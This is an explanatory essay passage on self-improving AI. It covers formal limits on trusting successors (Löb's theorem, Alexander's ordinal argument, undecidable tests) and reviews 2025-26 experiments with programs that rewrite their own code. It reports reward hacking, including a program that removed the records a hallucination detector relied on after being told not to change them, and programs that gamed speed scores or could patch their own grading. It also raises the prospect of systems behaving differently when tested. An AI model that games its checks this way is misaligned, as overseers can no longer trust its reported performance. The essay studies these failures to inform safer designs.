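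Legg and Hutter's formula would make the proofs harder still. An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, so the machine can show that the weight is at least a certain size by producing a short program, but to show that the weight is small, it has to prove that no short program exists. Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms can rule out shorter programs only up to some fixed length. The machine therefore can't always prove that an environment where the rewrite does badly has too little weight to matter.

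### Löb's theorem and the weaker successor

A successor may rewrite itself, so the original system has to show that the successor's choices will be good without knowing what they are. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors of the same design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

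Let □P mean "the system can prove P". For any system that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem is:

if the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though we might expect a sensible system to accept this for every statement.

To see why this matters, suppose a parent system takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe.

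1. The parent considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule.
2. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will first prove the action safe.
3. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it needs the statement "if the axioms prove that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, if the parent can prove that statement for an action, it can also prove that the action is safe.
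5. So either the parent can already prove that every possible action is safe, including poisoning the water supply, or it can't approve the successor.

The parent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms. Let T<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that everything T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let T<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A system that uses T<sub>5</sub> can trust one that uses T<sub>4</sub>. After five such approvals the successor uses T<sub>0</sub>, and it can't approve another successor in this way.

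The successor may be faster than its parent and better at planning and recall, but it can prove less. If the measure of intelligence gives enough weight to what a system can prove, every successor approved this way is less intelligent than its parent.

A system that can predict exactly what its successor will do doesn't need to trust it, because it can check each action directly. This is practical for a successor as simple as a thermostat, but to predict a more intelligent successor, the system would have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance.

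### The button that nobody presses

If a system has an axiom that its own proofs are always right, then by Löb's theorem it can prove every statement, including false ones. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, shows the kind of mistake this self-trust would allow.

An agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It can press the button today or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself, which has the same goal and rules. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only after proving that somebody will press the button. It trusts that proof, so it does nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

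This is another form of the value equation with γ = 1, which any constant value satisfies. Each day's confidence depends on the next day's, and "somebody will press it" is as consistent with this as "nobody will".

A deadline would solve the button problem, because the last version would have to press it. Discounting would also work. If pressing the button is worth 1 today and 0.9 tomorrow, the agent should press it today. But an optimiser whose only goal is to be highly intelligent eventually has neither a deadline nor a discount. It could keep handing the task to its successor, much as the optimiser that valued only its eventual score stayed offline for ever.

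Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around Löb's theorem, but regarded them as partial answers. One uses an unspecified number in the axioms to represent how many levels of trust remain. Each successor gets one level fewer than its parent, but because the number is never specified, all versions can share the same design.

In their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein listed the wider problem as one of four in designing highly reliable agents. They called it Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought we can't predict in detail what a mind more intelligent than ours will do.

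### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities can expect its successor to be right without proving it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of reasoning. Armstrong's observation didn't show that such agents would trust their successors, and Demski and colleagues set out to prove that they can.

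Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. An agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't want to modify that version. They prove that, under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the strongest version of this result, the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do, only that it will follow the same decision rule.

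The assumptions exclude much of what an intelligence-only optimiser might do:

- As in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, utility can't depend on the agent's own machinery. This excludes any measure that divides skill by computing time.
- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to a single observation. The planning-and-recall rewrite would change its responses to a great many.
- The agent has to know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

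The result also concerns agents that are content to stay as they are. It doesn't show how an agent could recognise a better design.

Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and hope to replace the last assumption using logical induction, the method based on a betting market. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent relies heavily on its early beliefs. The method doesn't yet support a suitable version of their decision theory.

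*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online draft, weakens the assumption that the agent knows how good its later choice will be. If the agent underestimates the value of that choice by at most 0.02, self-modification can look at most 0.02 better than leaving itself alone. The draft also argues that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

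A shrinking average error does little to protect a system that can damage itself permanently. If the agent makes a serious mistake at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error goes to zero but the mistakes never stop, and any one of them could be irreversible. Demski and colleagues also warn that an agent can't learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

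### Alexander's theorem about parents and children

The mathematician Samuel Alexander reached a more pessimistic result in *AGI and the Knight–Darwin Law* (2020). He argues that an idealised machine that designs another on its own, and knows enough about it, always produces a less intelligent one. He therefore thinks such machines obey a law similar to the Knight–Darwin Law, an old biological claim that no line of organisms can go on for ever with only one parent in each generation.

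He measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., followed by ω + 1 and so on to far larger ones. Ordinals can increase for ever, but any sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing must end.

Some computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints other such programs stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs, so one that prints only a program for 0 stands for 1. A program that prints programs for every counting number stands for ω. A machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose programs it knows to be valid.

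Suppose a parent knows its child's complete code and knows that everything the child knows is true. The parent can then write a program that runs the child and prints every program the child knows to stand for an ordinal. Because the parent knows that the child is right about these, it knows that its own program stands for an ordinal too. That ordinal is at least as large as the child's intelligence, and the parent's intelligence must be larger than that ordinal. So the child scores lower than its parent, and a line of such machines must eventually end because ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever.

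The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the machines have unlimited time, know every logical consequence of what they know, and never know anything false, and that the child gets no help from outside. A child with two parents could outscore both if each parent knew only part of its code.

The line can also be very long, since a machine at ω could design a child at one million, whose descendants could continue for another million generations. The theorem allows each generation to play better chess or prove ordinary theorems faster than the last, because Alexander's measure ignores both abilities. An optimiser would judge every generation less intelligent than its parent only if it used his measure.

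The theorem also allows a child to score higher than its parent on his measure, as long as the parent doesn't know both the child's code and its truthfulness. A parent could still create a more intelligent child if it had only good evidence that the child was truthful. If a parent knew both things about an exact copy of itself, the theorem would require the copy to score lower than the parent, which is impossible because their scores must be equal. So a machine of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

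### What a general test can't decide

Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can correctly assess every possible successor, so an optimiser without proofs can't rely on a perfect test instead. Their result applies to any performance score that depends only on the answers a program gives, and to any pass mark that some programs reach and others don't. No program can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether it reaches that mark.

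A successor might run a long calculation before its first move and then play perfect chess. It would be useless if the calculation never ended, and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every calculation, whether it will end.

The optimiser could reject every successor that it can't assess and still find many that it can. It could also test a successor on 1,000 moves, with a limit of one second per move. That test always gives a result, because the optimiser only has to run it. The theorem doesn't apply to time limits, since two programs can give the same answers at different speeds. But the test doesn't show how the successor will do after those 1,000 moves.

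Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, also proves that if a system gets no new information from outside, rewriting itself never enables it to solve a kind of problem that no program could have solved with the original information. This holds even if the system rewrites the part that does the improving, because a single program could simulate the whole process. But the result doesn't limit practical progress. For example, a system could keep storing answers to a problem it can already solve, and so answer more and more questions immediately.

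Lu also proves that no procedure can always tell whether a system's current answer is final, even if the system changes each answer at most once. For example, a system might answer that a program will run for ever, and change its answer if the program stops. If the program never stops, the first answer was right, but the system can't in general confirm this by waiting. An optimiser that waits for a successor's answers to settle has the same problem.

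Even agreement on several tests can mislead. In one of Lu's examples, a learner has to discover a rule about the last three binary digits of a number. Here are two possible rules:

- Answer yes if exactly one of the last two digits is 1.
- Answer yes if the third digit from the right is 1.

Both rules give the answer no for 3, which is 011 in binary, and yes for 5 and 6, which are 101 and 110. But they disagree on 1, which is 001. An optimiser that tested its successor only on 3, 5 and 6 couldn't tell which rule the successor had learned.

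If the optimiser knows that the successor follows one of a certain family of eight rules, testing it on 1, 2 and 4 is enough to determine its answer for every number. So a finite test can sometimes establish that a successor will always be right. But Lu proves that no general method can find a sufficient set of test questions for every finite family of programs, even if each family contains only two.

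### Accepting a rewrite on the evidence

People often verify ability greater than their own by looking at results. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have chosen its moves against the world chess champion, but they could see that it won. Similarly, a system that can't find the factors of a 300-digit number can check a successor's answer by multiplying. This method works best where solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and less well for a plan whose results will take decades to appear.

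Wu and colleagues use results of this kind in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. Their system compares a frozen candidate with its present version on fresh test questions, and accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough. They give a limit, such as 5 per cent, on the chance that the system will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. (Other descendants of the Gödel machine test rewrites on benchmarks without this lifetime limit.)

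An ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate isn't enough, because a system that tries many rewrites has many chances to be wrong. If it tests 20 useless rewrites independently, it has about a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the 5 per cent among all the attempts. One of their schedules allows attempt k an error rate of

0.05 / (k × (k + 1))

This gives 2.5 per cent to the first attempt, about 0.8 per cent to the second and 0.4 per cent to the third. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many attempts follow.

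The number of paired comparisons needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Suppose a rewrite raises the average score from 0.65 to 0.70. By one of their formulas, it needs about 9,500 comparisons to have a 90 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt, and about 14,700 on the tenth. If the improvement were half as large, the first attempt would need about 38,000.

In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method for calculating areas under curves. When it checked each candidate on eight tasks, it accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. The statistical Gödel machine accepted none and finished with slightly better settings, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. However, a simpler method that tested each candidate at the ordinary 5 per cent level also accepted none, and it took slightly less work than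 the statistical Gödel machine.

In simulations with noisier results, the statistical Gödel machine accepted a non-improvement in at most 0.2 per cent of runs, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the simpler method. But nearly all of the simpler method's extra mistakes were changes that had no effect. The statistical Gödel machine also rejected more of the useful changes and finished with lower scores. An optimiser aiming for a high final score may therefore do better by accepting some useless changes.

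Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in two rounds. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the original on 25,000 fresh draws, and the system accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher than the current version during development but scored 0.02 points lower on the fresh draws, so the system rejected it. This single run, with two decisions, is too short to test a lifetime guarantee.

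If every attempt uses the same limited amount of evidence, the system eventually stops approving candidates. Suppose each candidate plays ten games against the present version. A candidate that is no better has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten. From the seventh attempt, the schedule requires stronger evidence than that, so the system would reject even a perfect record. This problem resembles the sequence of weaker axioms, but it is much easier to fix, because candidates can play more games. Even at the thousandth attempt, 25 straight wins would be enough.

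The guarantee covers only the score in use, and assumes that the test questions represent the tasks that matter. Wu and colleagues also keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of past attempts where candidates can't change them. Zhang and colleagues give a reason for this precaution by proving that a program with full power to modify itself can eventually rewrite any part of its code, including the part that judges its rewrites. A rule against accepting lower scores is therefore secure only if something outside the program enforces it.

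## What happened when programs rewrote themselves under a fixed or a changing test

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built programs that rewrite their own code and keep the rewrites that score well on a test. None of these programs has intelligence as a terminal goal. Their designers wanted them to get better at programming, reviewing papers or assisting with research, and chose tests to match. But each program needs a rule for which rewrites to keep, and an optimiser that values only intelligence would need one too.

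Most of these systems change only the code around a large language model. This code gives the model instructions and tools, such as a file editor, and controls which earlier results it receives. The model itself does not change, so any gain comes from using it better.

### A coding program that edits its own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a single, simple coding program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the original Gödel machine's demand for proof and judged each rewrite by testing it. Their system repeats four steps:

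1. It picks a parent from an archive of programs, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into a copy of its code.
3. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best programs go on to attempt 200 in total.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

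A program could change its tools, its instructions to the language model and the order in which it worked. The researchers controlled the test, the archive and the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, the best program solved 50.0 per cent of a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, up from 20.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human programmer might have made the same useful changes, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or writing several solutions and choosing the best. The improved program also did better than the original with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the software faults, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original.

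According to Epoch AI, OpenAI judged in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers can't explain the whole rise from 20 to 50 per cent, since the same frozen model powered every version. But better tools might have helped the model use what it had memorised, so the rise on Polyglot, a less common test, is useful extra evidence.

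Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, bring together the scores of several simpler versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original program makes every rewrite | 39% | 28% |
| Parents chosen greedily by score | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

Without the archive, one bad rewrite weakens everything built after it. The archive also keeps programs that scored below their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best program, and a system that rejected every change that lowered the score would have discarded both. An optimiser that tests one rewrite at a time may therefore need to keep some versions that score lower by its own standard.

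The changes that most clearly made a program worse were those that left it unable to edit code. Li and colleagues report that 51.3 per cent of the programs generated in the SWE-bench run kept this ability, compared with 32.5 per cent in the versions without an archive or without self-improvement. This damage is easy to detect, because the system can test for it by giving the new program a file to edit.

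In a different experiment, a program's score rose without an improvement in the ability it was supposed to measure. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its results instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues scored programs out of 2 on how well they prevented this. One program reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached 2 after only two rewrites, although the model was still making up results. That program had removed the records that the detector used to recognise the problem, which it had been instructed not to change.

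The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the program, and they found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it evidently wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the program could still change what the detector read. Omohundro's chess robot, which can raise its count of wins without playing, exploits a similar weakness.

### Judging a program by its descendants

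The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that a better coding program will also be better at rewriting itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is often not the case, and that a program's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore chooses parents by the scores of whole families. The new measure is called clade metaproductivity (CMP), where "clade" is the biologist Julian Huxley's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants.

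Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, give the formula for a program a:

CMP(a) = successes / (successes + failures)

The counts cover every test attempt by a and all its descendants. Suppose program A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 12 each, while program B solves 24 of 60 and its two children solve 33 each. A's own score is higher, 50 per cent to B's 40. But A's CMP is 54/180, or 30 per cent, and B's is 90/180, or 50 per cent, so the system would usually choose B as the next parent.

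CMP resembles the circular idea that a good design is one that builds good designs, but it isn't circular, because every success and failure comes from an outside test. When we used a purely circular score, averaged over what each design builds, all the designs tied. Under CMP, the test results separate them. A program also gains nothing by making many copies of itself, because CMP is an average.

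CMP has a different weakness because it depends on which descendants the system has happened to create. A good program whose only two descendants happen to be weak scores poorly until it has more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine allows for this by drawing a random score for each program from the range that fits its record, so programs with short records still have a chance of being chosen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) points out that a new rewrite has no record, so its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the rewrite contains.

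They tried to do better by predicting a rewrite's score before running it. In each experiment they first tested 96 rewrites, then fitted a formula that used the parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the rewrite. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores, with a rank correlation between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

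Even weak predictions might help a system choose which programs to test. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, the method used GPT-4o to find a program that solved 87.0 per cent of the tasks held back for the final comparison. Choosing parents by the Huxley method gave 85.1 per cent with the same number of test runs, and the original program scored 81.2. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two methods runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so there may be no real advantage. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods were almost level, at 86.6 and 86.5 per cent. An optimiser that had to judge a rewrite without running it would rely entirely on such predictions.

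### Rewriting the part that makes the rewrites

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, but the procedure that reads its test results and writes the instruction for the next improvement never changes. This may not matter much for coding, since a program that gets better at coding can carry out the instruction better. But a program that got better at writing poetry would probably be no better at rewriting its own code.

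Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* by putting two parts into one editable program. One part does the task and the other rewrites the program, including itself. The researchers still controlled the tests, the frozen language models and, in the main experiments, the choice of parent programs.

The resulting system improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine, though nobody had designed it for coding. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and at designing rewards for training robots, tasks on which the older system did poorly unless people adapted it. Some of its rewrites gave it a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance.

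These changes also worked on other subjects. The researchers took programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce graders for Olympiad mathematics. The programs were still good at making improvements, and in a further comparison nearly all of the benefit came from the part that does the rewriting. So skill at improving programs can be partly separate from skill at any one task, and a system can acquire it by testing the programs it makes. The gains came on fixed sets of tasks over a limited number of rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't established that such improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

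### Grades that the program never sees

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built to improve a program that does AI research, such as training a model to reach a target. The program gets a public score for each of its attempts at a task and hands in one solution, which the system grades on private data. The system keeps a rewrite of the program only if its average private grade is the highest so far. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite can't win by using more resources.

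A rewrite could change how the program searched for solutions, what it remembered and which solution it submitted, but not the rule for keeping rewrites. A separate program proposed the rewrites and had access to the private grades of earlier versions, so the grades were hidden only from the program being graded.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A program that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover.

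But the final version did better than the earlier version from step 47 on only two of the four benchmarks, and worse on the other two. This is the planning-and-recall problem in a real system, and the designers had settled it in advance when they chose which tasks counted toward the average grade.

Random variation in the grades can also make a useless rewrite look good. Suppose the grading error had a standard deviation of 0.01 and none of the 99 rewrites made any difference. The highest grade would still be about 0.025 too high, which is a third of the gain that AIDE² recorded. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one lucky grade can misdirect all the later search. The Statistical Gödel Machine guards against this by requiring stronger evidence, while AIDE² takes the highest grade. Its results on the outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of progress than the grade.

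The researchers also looked for reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. They asked several versions to write faster code for graphics processors. They showed each version only how fast its code ran in isolation, then checked whether the code was also fast in a real training run. The original program hacked the reward in about 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent), and the final version in about 12 (32 per cent). Nobody had selected the rewrites for hacking less. The final program's instructions include a reminder that a private score will decide the result. This may have helped, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

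In one rewrite, the program repaired a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed. After the patch, a single failure no longer ruined the whole evaluation. This was a sensible repair, but it shows that the program could affect its own grading, so it may also be able to make unfair changes.

Finally, Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the improved program was better at making improvements. The version from step 47 proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built program proposed them in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the step 47 version and 0.782 with the human-built program. Six runs could easily have missed a modest difference, but they showed no sign that self-improvement had started to accelerate.

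### Models that reward themselves

A language model can also grade its own answers and learn from the grades, with no outside test. Training then changes the grader too, because the grader is the model being trained.

The results so far are mixed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that a model judging itself improved only a little, and that a separate reward model trained on outside preferences did better than the standard self-rewarding methods. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-driven rewards as often unstable and prone to drift, where the standard gradually moves away from what its designers intended.

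*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains one way this training can break down. The model learns by comparing an answer it prefers with one it rejects. As training goes on, the preferred and rejected answers grow more alike, until there is almost no difference left to learn from. The paper proposes keeping the contrast by having the model score answers from its original version alongside its new ones.

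There is also a theoretical case in favour of self-reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for a version in which the reward for an answer y to a question x is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

This reward makes likely answers more likely, which is useful if the most likely answer is usually right. Suppose instead that the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. In one simple form of this training, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The wrong answer rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. The model's rewards rise as it becomes more confident, even though it is no more accurate. R-Zero's majority votes, which became less accurate from round to round, had the same weakness.

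### Evaluators that change along with the programs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator change too, but checks each new evaluator against outside evidence. It takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The system works in periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays frozen and scores every program.
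2. Meanwhile, the system evolves rival evaluators and tests them on cases with known answers, such as scientific papers with real accept or reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over only if it scores higher than the present evaluator on those cases.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

The system judges each evaluator by a cautious estimate of its accuracy, so that a lucky run doesn't get it promoted. The estimate is the 5th percentile of the range of accuracies that fit the evaluator's record. A rival that was right in 9 of 10 cases gets about 0.64 and one that was right in 80 of 100 gets about 0.73, so the second ranks higher.

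In the Red Queen system, the researchers kept control of the known answers and the code that manages the scoring. Nearly everything else can change, including the programs that do the tasks, the evaluators and the program that makes the rewrites. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the system judges a new standard by how well it agrees with the known answers, regardless of how the old evaluator would have rated it.

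Iacob and colleagues compared this with a similar search under a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a set of demanding software tasks, the Red Queen program solved 23 of the held-out tasks (82.1 per cent) and the program from the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0 per cent), but there were only 28 of these tasks. On Polyglot, the Red Queen program solved 119 of 166 tasks (71.7 per cent) and the other program solved 116 (69.9 per cent).

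It is also doubtful that the changing evaluator, which reviewed the code that the programs wrote, produced the gain on DeepSWE. The winning program appeared after three changes of reviewer, and the reviewers up to that point had approved almost everything, including nearly all the faulty code. A much later reviewer rejected most of the faulty code, but also most of the correct code. Most of the rewrites changed code that the reviewer and the programmer shared, so attempts to improve the reviewer may have helped the programmer.

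The difference was larger for writing scientific papers, a task that has no test with known answers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the Red Queen writer's papers, compared with 21.8 per cent for a writer that evolved under a fixed reviewer. No human reviewer saw any of the papers, so we know only that the writer became better at satisfying AI reviewers, including some it hadn't trained against.

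Experiments that removed parts of the system show why a fixed AI reviewer is risky. In one, the reviewer never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, probably more because of its blind spots than because the papers were good. On papers with known decisions, the same reviewer was right about 78 per cent of the time, while the full system found a reviewer that was right about 95 per cent of the time, though with a wide margin of error. In grading mathematical proofs, the system agreed with human graders 67 per cent of the time in its full form and 56 per cent of the time with a fixed evaluator.

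Iacob and colleagues don't report a version that replaces its evaluators without checking them against known answers, so their comparisons support changing the evaluator but don't measure how much the check contributes. The problems with self-rewarding models suggest that the check matters a good deal, although those experiments trained a model's weights rather than rewriting code.

The check didn't remove every bias. A reviewer that evolved in the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but accuracy on papers with known decisions fell from 84 to 80 per cent. The remedy also treats every such acceptance as a mistake, so the system would have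 rewarded reviewers for rejecting those papers even if the AI writer had learned to produce good ones.

### Old scores after the rules change

A system that changes its test but keeps its old scores can go on using a program that now fails. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with programs that must check for permission before each protected action. A rewrite can save time by remembering the last answer and checking again only when the user's own access record changes. Such rewrites passed every test at first.

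The researchers then changed the rules so that a permission could end without any change to that record. The faster programs went on acting after permission had ended, while the slow original still worked correctly. In 22 of 48 experiments, a system that ranked programs by their old scores kept an unsafe program even though its archive also contained a correct one.

When the system refreshed its scores, it chose a correct program in all 48 experiments, as judged by the updated tests. New combinations of events that the tests didn't cover still exposed 3 unsafe programs, compared with 25 when the system relied on old scores.

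The time-saving rewrite was helpful under the old rules but harmful under the new ones, though its code never changed. A system that evaluates each rewrite only when accepting it would miss this, as well as any original fault that the first tests didn't cover.

Rejecting bad rewrites may not be enough even after the system discovers a fault in its current program, because the faulty program keeps running if every proposed replacement also fails. Zhang and colleagues found it safer to return to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or to stop if there isn't one.

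### Keeping the test out of reach

A program can sometimes influence a test even when part of the test is hidden from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector was hidden from the program, but it read records that the program could change. AIDE² kept its private grades from the program, but the program could still patch part of the grading. Designers therefore have to protect every record that the score depends on, as well as the evaluator and the test data, which the Statistical Gödel Machine locks away.

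The evaluator can change, as it does in the Red Queen system, but something else must then stay fixed. In that system, it is the set of known answers, which came from human judgements or running code. PowerPlay, which sets its own tasks, also needs a reliable way to check whether it has solved them.

The Red Queen system checks evaluators against known answers. If those answers are all human judgements, it can't show that an evaluator has surpassed human judgement, because it would count every correct disagreement with them as an error. For a system far more capable than people, known correct answers may be available only where solutions are easy to check.

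The experiments were also small. Most of the systems tried between 80 and a few hundred rewrites around a frozen model. A program in such a search can cheat by accident, when a rewrite happens to raise the score and the system keeps it. A far more capable system could deliberately look for weaknesses in the test, or recognise when it was being tested and behave differently afterwards. The fall in reward hacking under AIDE² is encouraging, but it comes from 38 cases and one underlying model. It gives little basis for predicting what would happen if a system could also retrain the model, or if the model were much better at finding loopholes.

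When SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative, researchers could turn to other tests, because they wanted programs that write good software and cared about the score only as evidence of that. An intelligence-only optimiser might have no reason to do the same, and would have none if its goal were the score itself. To want a better test, it would need some idea of intelligence beyond the score, and its designers would have to specify that idea too.
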